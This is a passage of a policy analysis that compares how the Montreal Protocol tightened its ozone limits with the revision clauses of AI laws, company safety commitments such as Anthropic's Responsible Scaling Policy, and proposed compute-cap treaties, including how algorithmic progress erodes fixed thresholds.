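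Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used countries' ratification dates to estimate how much one country's decision to ratify the protocol sped up or delayed the others'. Dugoua cites this work for the view that the trade measures promoted full participation. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments. The association may not be causal, because governments that favour open trade may favour treaties in general.

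The threat of sanctions was believable because the parties would gain from carrying it out. Many sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, but these would stop CFC production from moving to countries that didn't limit it.

The trade ban also gives adjustments much of their force. A government can escape a stricter limit only by leaving the treaty, and leaving would now cut it off from nearly every supplier and customer of controlled substances. For HFCs this pressure is still weak, because the Kigali Amendment's ban on trade with countries outside it starts only in 2033.

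Kyoto's main penalty for missing a target was a larger cut later. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to make up 130 tonnes in the next period. But as Barrett points out, the country's next target required its consent, so it could insist on a looser one that cancelled the penalty. The Paris Agreement has no penalty, and the United States has left it twice.

A trade ban would be much harder to design for greenhouse gases. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but two identical products from the same country may have caused very different emissions, depending on how their factories got electricity. Restrictions harsh enough to force countries to join could also start a trade war, especially if those countries thought their targets were unfair. The difference between the treaties is due partly to the nature of the problem and partly to weak drafting.

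### Paying for the switch

Developing countries also had a financial incentive to join. The Multilateral Fund, which the parties agreed to set up in 1990, pays their "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying. For example, if a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on new equipment and saves $200,000 on materials as a result, the incremental cost is $800,000. The fund pays for factory conversions, training and technical advice. It also supports the government offices that issue import licences and collect data in 147 developing countries.

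Rich countries contribute to the fund according to the scale used for United Nations dues. Barrett reports that by July 2007 they had paid in $2.27 billion, or about $140 million a year since the fund began work in 1991. The package for 2024–2026 provided more than twice as much a year. The parties then agreed on a smaller package for 2027–2029.

Under Kyoto, rich countries could instead pay for emissions cuts in developing countries by buying credits at a market price. This was an expensive way to deal with HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Barrett cites an estimate that factories could have eliminated these emissions for less than €100 million, which would have saved €4.6 billion in credits. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling HCFC-22, so they had a reason to make more HCFC-22. Paying only the agreed cost of a project avoids most of this problem,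 provided the fund can determine the true cost.

Funding helped developing countries accept stricter limits, above all in 2007. However, the governments most likely to propose faster cuts may have to pay for other countries' cuts as well as their own. This could be one reason no party has formally proposed a faster HFC schedule.

### DuPont and the other producers

Governments could control CFCs by regulating a small number of chemical companies. Parker and Young, in *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*, note that fewer actors could therefore block a deal than in climate policy. DuPont, the largest producer, had a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. Yet CFCs brought in only 2.2 per cent of its revenue in 1986, whereas an oil company that gave up fossil fuels would lose most of its business.

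DuPont resisted controls at first, and one of its executives told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s, but manufacturers ended this research around 1981, when the new Reagan administration made regulation unlikely. In 1986 DuPont supported an international freeze. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the treaty and days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, it promised to stop making CFCs.

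In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) thinks DuPont's motives remain unclear. The company cared about its public image, CFCs were not especially profitable, and it had a good chance of beating foreign rivals in the market for replacements. A common limit on CFCs suited DuPont because it closed the old market to its competitors too. By 1990, Imperial Chemical Industries, whose interests had shaped Britain's opposition to strict controls, had also seen the commercial opportunity in replacements.

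No comparable group of methyl bromide users stood to gain from limits on the chemical. Strawberry growers faced the cost of changing how they treated their soil and had no replacement to sell, which helps explain why they fought for exemptions long after the CFC makers had come to support limits.

### What the United States expected to gain

In 1987 the EPA estimated what the United States would gain from following the protocol's original limits, alone or with other countries. Sunstein cites the figures from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*.

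| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benefits to the United States (billion 1985 dollars) | none | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States (billion 1985 dollars) | none | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits came mainly from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected that, without controls, the disease would cause more than five million additional deaths in the United States by 2165. The result depends heavily on how one values deaths so far in the future, and the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if the benefits of the United States acting alone had been only a tenth as large, they would still have been more than six times the cost.

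Acting alone, the United States would mostly have delayed ozone loss, because by 2100 growing CFC use elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone as if it had done nothing. The American government therefore had a strong interest in a treaty, but it didn't need other countries' promises before it started. It had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Barrett's explanation of the treaty's success depends on this combination, which is unusual because in most collective problems a country that acts alone loses more than it gains.

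American officials saw the Kyoto Protocol very differently. Influential estimates at the time suggested that the United States would lose from it even if every party complied. Sunstein argues that these estimates shaped the country's position, but he does not endorse them.

Costs and benefits also explain only part of the ozone negotiations. Europeans faced a risk of skin cancer too, but Britain, France and Italy, which gave great weight to jobs and export earnings, urged caution in 1987. The EPA's figures, which cover the original 50 per cent cut, help explain why the United States wanted that treaty, but the later move to a ban depended on new evidence of damage and on how quickly industry could find replacements.

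### Expert advice on particular uses

The protocol's technical experts examine alternatives one use at a time. They can report whether a certain solvent has a safe replacement, what the replacement costs and which factories would find it hard to adopt. A government that opposes a limit therefore has to answer evidence about its own industries.

According to UNEP, meetings in The Hague in October 1988 settled what the economic panel would study, more than two months before the treaty entered into force. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers the protocol's close integration of scientific, economic and technological factors one of its main innovations.

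The Paris Agreement's global stocktake, by contrast, is not allowed to single out countries. Every government could accept the first stocktake's global figure without accepting responsibility for any part of the shortfall in emissions cuts.

The restriction exists because experts can establish that a solvent is replaceable, but no technical study can settle what share of the world's emissions cuts India or Germany should make. That depends on income, past emissions and ideas of fairness. Experts could still assess the alternatives for steel, cement or lorries in more detail, and governments would find those assessments harder to ignore than a world total.

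In November 2026, the ozone treaty's parties limited regular reports from their methyl bromide and foam advisory committees to one every two years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. This saves money as the remaining uses shrink, but new information about alternatives may reach the parties later.

### Did the limits merely follow the technology?

The parties may have tightened the limits only because substitutes had become cheap, in which case the adjustments recorded a change that industry was already making. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement for one of its main CFCs in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives immediately before and after the treaty's signing. Barrett's theory of environmental treaties also predicts that many countries will join only when cooperation costs little,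 which is when they would have done much of the work without a treaty.

However, companies still had to test the patented substitutes for toxicity, find cheap ways to produce them and redesign refrigerators and other equipment. When manufacturers abandoned their research around 1981, they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Without regulation, they had little prospect of selling the substitutes.

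Dugoua tested whether the treaty revived this research by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes. The comparison group was other industrial chemicals that were unrelated to ozone and had followed similar trends before 1987. From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400 per cent on the earlier average of 5.4. A second method, which compared the substitutes as a group with a matched, weighted mix of other chemicals, gave an increase of about 135 per cent.

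Dugoua found no rush to patent substitutes once governments signed the treaty. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have hurried to patent them before a rival could. Monthly applications rose gradually, and 87 per cent of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had not done so before. DuPont and Allied, another American producer, filed some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a head start, but most of their patents came after 1989.

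These numbers make the treaty's own effect look more certain than it is. Six months after the signing, the Ozone Trends Panel published findings that gave firms a reason to work on CFC substitutes but not on the comparison chemicals. The difference in patents became statistically significant only in 1989, so the method cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the new science. Dugoua found a sharp rise for substitutes used only in industrial processes, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, but the science could have led firms to expect strict national laws even without a treaty.

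Researchers also disagree somewhat about how far people expected the treaty. Dugoua takes the flat patent numbers before 1987 as a possible sign that few firms expected it. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found that world CFC production rose before the talks because countries wanted a higher baseline. Both findings could be right if producers expected some limit, but not one strict enough to justify expensive research.

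Limits most likely encouraged new technology, which in turn made tighter limits possible. Governments agreed to the first cuts in 1987 because recycling, more efficient use and pump sprays made them cheap. Those cuts gave firms a market for substitutes that were harder to develop, and as the expected cost fell, governments could agree to a ban. On this account, a modest first limit was useful because firms believed that governments would enforce it.

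Two further cases suggest that stricter limits need something besides cheap substitutes. The price of solar panels fell, but governments did not strengthen their 2030 targets considerably in response. The parties have not tightened the HFC limits either, although Chinese manufacturers switched to a less damaging refrigerant because it was cheaper. Neither comparison is exact, since solar panels cannot simply replace coal in a steelworks and the Chinese refrigerant is itself an HFC.

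The adjustment procedure mainly added speed and coverage to the ozone treaty. Each decision became binding within months, even on countries that had set no early deadlines of their own, for CFCs in the 1990s and for HCFCs after 2007. Nobody can say exactly how much consumption this prevented, because there is no record of when those countries would have acted without it.

### The missing CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Every country was supposed to stop producing it by 2010, apart from any exempted uses. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, while countries were reporting almost no production.

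Old foam still leaks CFC-11, so some emissions were expected, but leaks could not easily explain a rise. That July EIA reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

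The parties asked their expert panels to investigate, and Chinese authorities inspected factories and took action against illegal producers and users. Two studies in *Nature* in 2021 found that emissions from eastern China had dropped sharply and that global emissions in 2019 were back near their 2008–2012 average. The treaty's formal compliance procedure played little part because it relies mainly on the figures that governments submit, and those had shown nothing wrong.

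A limit of zero made the evidence much harder to dismiss. If China had still been allowed to produce large amounts of CFC-11, scientists would have had to show that its emissions came from production above the limit. Because legal production was close to zero, a sustained rise in emissions pointed to a breach somewhere. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, a country can emit more than it pledged without clearly breaking a rule.

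Detection still took about six years, and finding the source depended on stations downwind of eastern China. Similar production in parts of Africa, South America or South Asia might have been much harder to locate. Measurements can also differ from reported emissions without revealing who is responsible, as with the unexplained HFC-23 emissions.

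## Revision clauses in existing AI laws and company commitments

Several AI laws and company commitments already provide for their own revision. By December 2026, lawmakers and companies had loosened these rules at least as much as they had tightened them. The European Union postponed some of the main duties in its AI Act, and the AI company Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise to withhold dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Both added new requirements at the same time.

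| Rule | Who can change it | What prompts a review | If nobody acts | Change by December 2026 | Closest treaty mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute threshold | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | New technology, if the Commission sees a need | Threshold stays | None | Collective decision |
| EU AI Act, start dates | Parliament and Council, by a new law | Nothing fixed | Duties begin on the set dates | Later dates for high-risk systems | Fixed schedule |
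| EU code of practice | EU AI Office, with companies and experts | New technical standards | Code stays | No revision known | Pledge backed by a law |
| California's SB 53, definitions | State legislature | Yearly report by a state department | Definitions stay | First report due by 1 January 2027 | Expert review without a decision |
| Seoul commitments | Each company, for its own framework | Nothing fixed | Frameworks stay | Mixed | Self-chosen pledge |
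| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's board | The company's own judgement | Policy stays | More reporting, weaker central promise | Self-chosen pledge |
| White House accord | The government and six companies, by agreement | Nothing reported | Promises stay as they are | First deadlines added | Joint pledge |

### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law identifies these models by a threshold for the computation used in training, which the European Commission's *Article 51* sets at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning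 from a scientific panel. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reads Article 51 as giving the Commission a statutory duty to keep the threshold up to date, but the duty applies only "when necessary" (ai-act-law.eu), and the Commission decides when that is. The article's two examples of relevant change support opposite revisions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers can build an equally capable model with less computation, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, since more companies can reach 10²⁵ with models that are no longer especially advanced. In 2025, lobbyists asked for an increase to 10²⁶. Under that threshold, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would escape the extra duties unless the Commission designated it individually.

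This power resembles the Montreal Protocol's adjustments more closely than any other AI rule does. Under Article 97 of the Act, the Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts the change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold applies throughout the EU without a new law or national ratification. The ozone treaty's parties must review their limits at least every four years, but the AI Act sets no date for reconsidering this threshold, so 10²⁵ remains in force if the Commission does nothing, even if the technology changes.

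### The postponed start dates

The AI Act also phases in its duties on a fixed schedule. In 2026 the EU changed the later stages with a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates below come from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. "High-risk" systems include those used in hiring, education and migration control.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
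|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | already in force |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | already in force |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. If lawmakers had missed that date, the duties would have applied, so the default favoured the stricter rule. But the schedule was set in ordinary legislation, which a majority can amend, and the EU did so in only about eight months.

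Companies had worried that standards and technical guidelines were not ready, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. This is a serious argument for delay because a company may not know how to comply with a general duty until someone has written the details. When some growers could not yet replace methyl bromide, the parties to the Montreal Protocol kept the ban date and exempted particular uses. The EU instead moved the date for every high-risk system of the same type, including those whose makers were ready.

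The Omnibus also tightened some rules by banning more AI practices and giving the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). On balance it still loosened the Act, because the new dates delay the main requirements for makers of high-risk systems by a year or more. The law's basic approach survived and most of the changes concern deadlines, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS stresses in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. But this was the first time the EU had amended the Act, and nothing prevents it from postponing the same duties again.

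The Act also requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission can add a high-risk use by the same procedure as for the compute threshold, but a new ban requires legislation.

### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show compliance with the Act. Under Article 56, the AI Office must, as appropriate, "encourage and facilitate" reviews of the code, particularly when new standards emerge. The article sets no deadline for a review and does not require the result to be stricter. The code's safety and security chapter does require companies to reassess their own safety frameworks at least every twelve months.

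If the AI Office made the code much stricter, companies could decline to sign the new version and show compliance in some other way, which limits how far a revision can go without industry's agreement. But a company that leaves the code must still obey the Act, so it can't avoid the underlying duties as easily as a country can avoid a Paris target by leaving the agreement. Article 53, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, also lets the Commission directly amend the lists of technical information that developers must document.

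### California's yearly review

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it.

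The department reports to the legislature, which must pass a new law to change anything. SB 53 therefore has something like the ozone treaty's regular expert assessments, but no quick way to act on them. The yearly report could still put pressure on legislators, especially if the department found that the definitions had started to miss dangerous models. But the report covers only which companies and models the law applies to, not whether the companies' duties are strict enough.

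SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The state can fine a company for not following its framework, but not simply for replacing it with a weaker one. Enforcing pledges this way may encourage companies to promise less, as the ratchet did in Gallier and Sturm's game.

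### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

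The Seoul text says that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they will explain any changes publicly. This is weaker than the Paris Agreement's rule on progression, because companies can loosen their approaches as well as tighten them, as long as they give a reason. The Seoul text also has no recurring deadline like the one in the Paris pledge cycle, so a company can leave its framework unchanged without missing a deadline under the text.

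### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. In early versions, a model that reached a certain level of ability required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, but does not need its consent, so the company can revise the policy on its own. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. The ozone treaty's secretariat, by contrast,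 must circulate a proposed adjustment six months before the parties decide on it.

Anthropic keeps a public list of changes, so this history is easier to trace than that of most company rules. The table sorts the main changes by whether they require more or less of the company.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened or narrowed | Anthropic's reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that can speed up AI research, written reports on models and safeguards | Regular tests every six months instead of three, no fixed safety margin, ability to replicate no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Three months led to rushed tests, and the science did not support a precise margin |
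| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Abilities do not fall neatly into levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Public goals, regular risk reports, some outside reviews | No unconditional promise to meet the full safety standard | One company pausing alone could leave careless rivals in the lead |
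| 3.1, April 2026 | None | AI research threshold requires faster overall progress, not just more productive researchers | Clearer statement of the original intent |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Company must disclose that it has removed material from a public report | Fewer employees must see the complete report, AI research threshold excludes steady or slowing progress | Sensitive information, and a focus on runaway acceleration |

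Version 3.3, released in May 2026, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". That description does not show whether the new definition covers more models or fewer.

#### Changing a rule after missing it

With version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced a test of how well models work on their own, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the required safety margin, which was meant to ensure that models stayed well short of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought the risk from all four was minimal.

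The new version doubled the testing interval and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic had technical reasons for both changes, and it disclosed shortfalls that outsiders would probably not have found. But the episode shows a weakness of any pledge that its author can rewrite, because Anthropic could bring the requirement closer to its practice. When Zambia exceeded its HFC limit, by contrast, the other parties asked for a plan to return to compliance, and the limit stayed the same.

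The timing of version 2.2 raises a similar doubt. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, eight days after narrowing the security standard. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that tricking the safeguards was an easier way to get that access than stealing the model. This is plausible, but an outside reader can't tell whether the company changed the standard because of the threat or because of what its security team had managed to build in time.

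#### What version 3.0 gave up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 split this into plans that the company would follow whatever others did and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

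Anthropic's reason is a collective problem that climate negotiators also face. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on advanced models. The company admitted that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has a clear lead in developing highly capable AI, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a close competitor is careless, which is the case that matters most. The EU's conditional offer to deepen its Kyoto target had the same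 weakness.

The think tank GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes the new reports and public goals but points out that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself. It worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That is a reasonable view of one company's policy, though it implies that the earlier promise might have failed when it was needed. Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the plain wording of the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model whose risks are intolerable. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets each company define those risks and change its approach if it explains why.

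Version 3.0 replaced some firm requirements with a roadmap of goals that Anthropic itself sets and grades. The company will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it can't reach it, which is a softer form of the Paris progression rule. The early record is fairly good. In February 2026 Anthropic set the goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme. It succeeded on 6 October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had been only moderately confident of success, so the target was a meaningful one. But no outsider chose the goal or set its difficulty.

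#### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the development of better AI, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force, but said that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed it and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The company replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

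Under the new definition, a company would meet the threshold if its AI could replace all its research staff at competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if AI had probably helped to double the pace of progress and the trend seemed likely to speed up further. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency normally each grow threefold in a year, normal progress is ninefold a year, and double the pace would be 81-fold a year.

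Version 3.4 then made the threshold harder to reach by excluding cases where AI only keeps progress steady. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools kept it at the usual pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic says it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this was difficult to define.

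On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The evaluation group METR had reviewed Anthropic's confidential August report and calculated that the figures in it implied progress at 1.97 times the normal pace. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The forecasts behind the November decision are not public, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

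Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to closer monitoring of its own AI development, more ambitious security research and outside review of its risk reports, but does not by itself require the company to stop. The policy recommends that the industry adopt security that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but Anthropic has not promised to meet this standard alone.

Later that month the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's recent voluntary steps as a start towards following rules that he wants legislators to adopt, including limits on the speed of AI development. The pause is good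 evidence that a company may do more than its written policy requires, but the company can also end the pause.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. It promised independent audits and other controls but gave no dates. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

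On 3 December, the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By the end of the month, each company must hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The companies are also due to publish a roadmap of technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by then, according to CFi.CN's Chinese financial news report *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls. Reviews by the companies' boards also have January dates, Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Faisal notes that missing a deadline carries no penalties.

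No published account of the accord mentions a procedure for raising the minimum standards later. No review date or voting rule is known, and nothing appears to require a second version to be stricter than the first. The government could ask for higher standards, but without a new law the companies would have to agree. Agreement may be easier among six companies than among 195 countries, but the most reluctant company could still keep the common standard low or refuse to follow it.

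The December meeting does show that the signatories can add to the accord, since within ten weeks they set dates for promises that had none. Two bodies could each recommend stricter standards after January, though the companies could still decline to adopt them. The task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-member board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

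## Which treaty mechanisms could transfer to AI safety agreements

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would limit AI training, but governments have not adopted any of them. Most drafts use a compute threshold, as the EU's AI Act does, because regulators can estimate the computation before training starts, while nobody can reliably predict what an untrained model will be able to do. But developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. An AI treaty would therefore depend even more than the Montreal Protocol did on a mechanism for tightening its limits.

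### How four proposals would revise their limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a ban on models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulation of those above 10²¹. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that dangerous AI will need less computation over time, but give no rule for choosing a new figure. The parties would also negotiate to create an agency that could adjust both thresholds, or lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Until that agency existed, a government that opposed a lower limit could argue that the yearly review was only a discussion.

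Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their ban would also start at 10²⁴ operations, or at 10²³ for further training of existing models. Training runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

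An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would govern this agreement by consensus. A technical body would propose new thresholds, and its Director-General could change one immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so either country could block it. The Council could also amend the agreement without ratification by the other parties. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The remaining parties could still use sanctions, and as a last resort military force, to stop it from building superintelligence.

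*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise a threshold above which models need audits. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause its development. The proposal has no voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the British institute wanted to pause a model and the American one did not. China has no official institute, though five Chinese organisations together do similar work.

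*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how such limits should end. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to a compute limit, and recommends a five-year term. During that term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or end the agreement.

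| | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Finke, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who revises the limit | Yearly conference, later an agency | Technical body and Executive Council | AI safety institutes | The parties, on an organisation's advice |
| Decision rule | None given | Consensus of the US and China | None given | Agreement of the parties |
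| If nobody acts | Limit stays | Limit stays | Threshold stays | Agreement ends after five years |
| Notice to withdraw | 6 months | 12 months | None given | 4 months |

Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to end the limit could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the limit to expire. Finke accepts that a fixed end date lets developers plan for a new race, but sees no better option yet. Progress in safety research is a much better indication of whether AI has become safe, but it is harder to verify than a date.

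Finke wants the notice period to be short so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building a data centre for the most advanced AI. Builders have completed one in about four months. Scher and colleagues instead want a slow exit, to give the remaining members time to remove the departing country's chips.

### Why a constant limit loosens

A limit on CFCs has much the same effect from one year to the next, because a tonne of CFC-11 destroys about as much ozone whenever a factory makes it. A given amount of computation does not correspond to a fixed level of danger. If the number of operations needed for a given capability is *C* today and falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will be *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years.

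Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. After three years, a capability that had taken 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take 10²⁵/27, or about 3.7 × 10²³, well below the threshold. A treaty that kept its limit at 10²⁴ for those three years would end up allowing models as capable as those that had needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations when it was signed.

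Several published estimates are close to this rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists yearly factors of 2.8 (a halving every eight months), about four, and about three. The last comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025) and is for the cost of running finished models rather than training them.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the models that reached each of several capability levels with the least training computation. Across those levels, the median reduction is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is about 60.

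| Yearly fall | What took 10²⁵ operations takes, after three years | Time until it takes only 10²⁴ |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10²² | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |

The 60-fold rate is probably too high to project over three years. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and part of that fall comes from training small models on the output of larger ones. If a treaty stopped the development of larger models, this source of progress might end. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* considers the estimate too high but also thinks a factor of three is too low.

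Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research that attributes most measured progress to a handful of such methods. Rates measured on the largest models may therefore overstate how fast a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²² would erode. Progress is uneven as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

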